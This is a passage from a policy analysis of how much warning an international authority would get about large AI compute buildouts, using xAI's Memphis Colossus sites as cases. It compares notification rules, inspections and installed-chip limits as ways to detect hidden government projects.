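How much a few fast builders matter depends on the rule. A registration rule can work reasonably well if most developers give a year's notice, even if a few don't. But an agreement to prevent any country from secretly gaining a large lead in AI has to deal with the fastest builder, even if no one else builds that quickly.

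### Did publicity and local support make the difference?

Another reply is that the Memphis projects are weak evidence about a secret one, because xAI built in the open with help from local officials. This is only partly true of Colossus 1. By June 5, crews had been working at the Electrolux factory for six weeks. Memphis councilwoman Yolanda Cooper-Sutton first heard of the project on the evening news that day, according to Michigan Public (2024). The chamber's president wouldn't confirm the location that day, although Local Memphis' *'True,' says Elon Musk* (2024) reported speculation about the factory.

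Local support helped xAI. ProPublica reports that the chamber assigned a five-member team to the company and promised it a "round-the-clock concierge service". The chamber also handled xAI's publicity and held at least 12 invitation-only meetings about the project, but none that were open to the public. It sent residents a mailer that misstated which government bodies were overseeing the facility.

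City officials who want a project to succeed can speed it up, and they have less reason to warn anyone about it. So an outside authority can't assume it will learn of a project just because the city knows.

The reply holds in another respect. xAI could hire openly, bring in turbines by road and let neighbors see the equipment. A company trying to hide a site of the same size would need a cover story for the power and cooling, or would have to spread the work over many places, and either would probably slow it down.

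### Does a gigawatt still take long enough?

Nobody is known to have built a gigawatt site in less than a year, which is the strongest evidence that some warning time remains. Colossus 2 took at least 13 months, even with an existing warehouse and a former power plant. If an authority had begun a 180-day response when site work started, it would have had more than seven months left when it finished.

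This reply works for rules that begin at a gigawatt and for sites that start from nothing, but it is less useful once the first cluster is running. By April 2026, Colossus 2 was large enough for many purposes and could double in about two months. An authority that had waited until the site approached a gigawatt would have had very little warning, although the site had been visible for more than a year.

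### What a determined government could do

A government can change many of the rules and prices that limit companies. It can exempt a project from air permits, as Mississippi did for xAI's temporary turbines. It can also take over a factory, move ahead of other buyers for equipment, or redirect electricity from other users to the data center. Epoch AI acknowledges that a well-funded government project, which it compares to the Manhattan Project, could shorten lead times.

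A government may also have its own power supply. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts. A few could in principle run 100,000 H100s, which needed 170 to 210 MW of facility power at Colossus 1. Using the reactors for computing would take warships out of service, so this is possible but unlikely.

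Chips are harder for governments to get by decree. Making AI chips requires fewer than 20 factories, according to Scher and Thiergart, and most governments don't control any of them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which includes Scher, argues that a coalition controlling the chips, their factories and access to cloud computing could deter and detect projects in countries outside an agreement. Such control would limit a country with few chips much more than the United States, which already has many.

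Existing chips could still supply a hidden project. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the rest can probably be traced too, which would leave about a million untraced. That is a rough upper limit on what a hidden project could have, since the untraced chips probably don't all belong to one owner. But a tenth of them would be enough for a cluster the size of Colossus 1 in September 2024. According to the paper, a hidden site of that size would be difficult but not impossible.

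Faster construction is also usually harder to hide, because it puts more workers and deliveries on site at once. Gigawatt sites already need thousands of construction workers, according to Epoch AI. A government could reduce the risk of being noticed by dividing 100,000 H100s among 20 sites. Scher and Thiergart calculate that each site would need only about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and cite an estimate of about 500 existing data centers with more than 10 MW. They think a government could afford a 30 percent cost penalty for splitting the training, but that figure is illustrative, not measured.

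A government with large domestic AI companies would gain computing power fastest by taking over data centers that are already running. Anthropic gained 276,000 H100-equivalents in less than a month through an ordinary commercial deal, and a government with emergency powers might need even less time. Rules about new buildings would give other countries no warning of such a takeover.

### How rules could provide earlier notice

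Rearranging the formula gives the latest useful date for a declaration. For a 90-day response to end before Colossus 1 reached 100 MW, the authority had to learn of the project by June 4, 2024, the day before the public did. For a 180-day response, the latest date was March 6, about seven weeks before the site work began. A rule that relies on visible construction would therefore give notice too late for a 180-day response, which needs an earlier trigger.

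| Rule change | What starts the count | Covers expansion | Covers a change of user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice when a company decides to build | Board decision, purchase or lease of the site | Only if the rule counts it as a new project | No |
| Notice of chip orders | Order or planned transfer | Yes | No |
| Notice of turbine orders | Order or lease | Only if the expansion needs more on-site generation | No |
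| Standing inspections at known sites | Equipment arriving, or a new contract | Yes | If operators have to declare users |
| Limit on installed chips | Application to exceed the limit | Yes | Only if approval depends on the user |

#### Notice at the decision to build

Requiring companies to file notice when they decide to build would provide the most warning if they plan far ahead. Filing a form would be easy, but early plans are commercially sensitive, and landowners may raise their prices if they learn who wants the site. The authority would also receive notice of many projects that are never built.

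The rule would depend on the company admitting that it has decided. Even an honest company might give only a little extra notice, because site selection can be quick. In Tennessee Firefly's *Elon Musk's xAI to build world's largest supercomputer in Memphis* (2024), the chamber's president said his team's work to bring xAI to the city took less than three weeks. Tying the duty to a purchase or lease would make it easier to enforce, since both leave documents. But companies can buy land through subsidiaries, so the rule would have to require them to disclose who will use the land.

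#### Notice of chip and turbine orders

Chip orders are easier to check than intentions because the seller also has a record of them. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips adds about half a year to a project. Notice at the time of the order could therefore give roughly 180 days of warning, enough for a 90-day response with three months to spare.

The original orders for some of the chips at Colossus 1 would have named Tesla as the buyer, so a useful rule also has to cover resales and transfers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires at least 14 days' notice before any planned transfer of AI chips. Nvidia said training at Colossus 1 began 19 days after the first rack arrived, so that notice would have come about 33 days before the first training run, which is barely enough time for a 30-day response. The draft avoids this problem by also requiring the authority's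 approval before the chips move.

Chip sellers and buyers would bear most of the burden, since they would have to disclose customers, quantities and destinations. A small number of manufacturers could report most new chips, but resellers and cloud companies would be harder to cover. A register of orders also wouldn't reveal chips that a country made in secret or had collected before the rule began.

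Turbine orders would provide a second sign for sites that generate their own power. Customers ordered only 846 gas turbines worldwide in 2025, few enough for a small office to check, though most had nothing to do with AI. A company can also lease existing mobile turbines instead of ordering new ones, and Colossus 2 was running 79 days after its first turbines arrived. A rule based on turbine orders would also need to cover leases and deliveries, and it would still miss sites that use grid power, fuel cells or piston engines.

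#### Standing inspections at known sites

Inspectors who already have access to a site can find signs earlier and also shorten the response time, because they know the equipment and the operator and can compare new deliveries with the last count. If this cut the response from 90 days to 30, the sighting of half-finished coolers at Colossus 2 on April 6 would have left up to 40 days to spare instead of coming 20 days too late.

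The number of sites is manageable if the rule covers only large ones. Epoch AI had tracked 86 by September 2026. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and that inspectors have dealt with 97 declared chemical weapons production facilities. In their draft, they suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

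Inspectors could count chips and check contracts almost immediately, but verifying what the chips are doing is harder. The 2025 Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* expects that governments could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One approach would require special hardware in the data centers and a separate facility that both sides trust. Companies would also have to accept some risk to their models and trade secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend limiting inspections to large-scale computing and using methods that protect confidential data.

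Inspections can't find undeclared sites. They would be most useful for expansions and changes of user, which construction notices cover poorly.

#### Limits on installed chips

A limit would require an operator to get permission before installing more than a set amount of computing capacity at a site. The operator would then have to wait while the government decided, so the response time would not use up the government's warning. Even a government that needed 180 days could decide before the extra chips ran, as long as the operator obeyed the rule.

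This makes the rule expensive for companies. A 90-day delay to 100 MW of capacity would postpone about $250 million to $300 million in revenue, based on Cleanview's estimate of what AI data centers earn. Operators would press for quick approvals and apply for more capacity than they need. The authority could reduce the cost by approving a schedule of expansions in advance, then checking each stage.

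A limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents would leave most data centers alone, but a violator could evade it by using several smaller sites. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. They chose the low limit partly to make distributed training impractical, though it requires monitoring many more owners.

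An installed-chip limit also has to be set in computing capacity rather than number of chips, or an operator could replace old chips with faster ones without asking permission. The limit doesn't physically stop a company or government from installing more chips. If one does, the warning time is again given by the original formula, and the first sign may come when only the chip delivery remains before operation.
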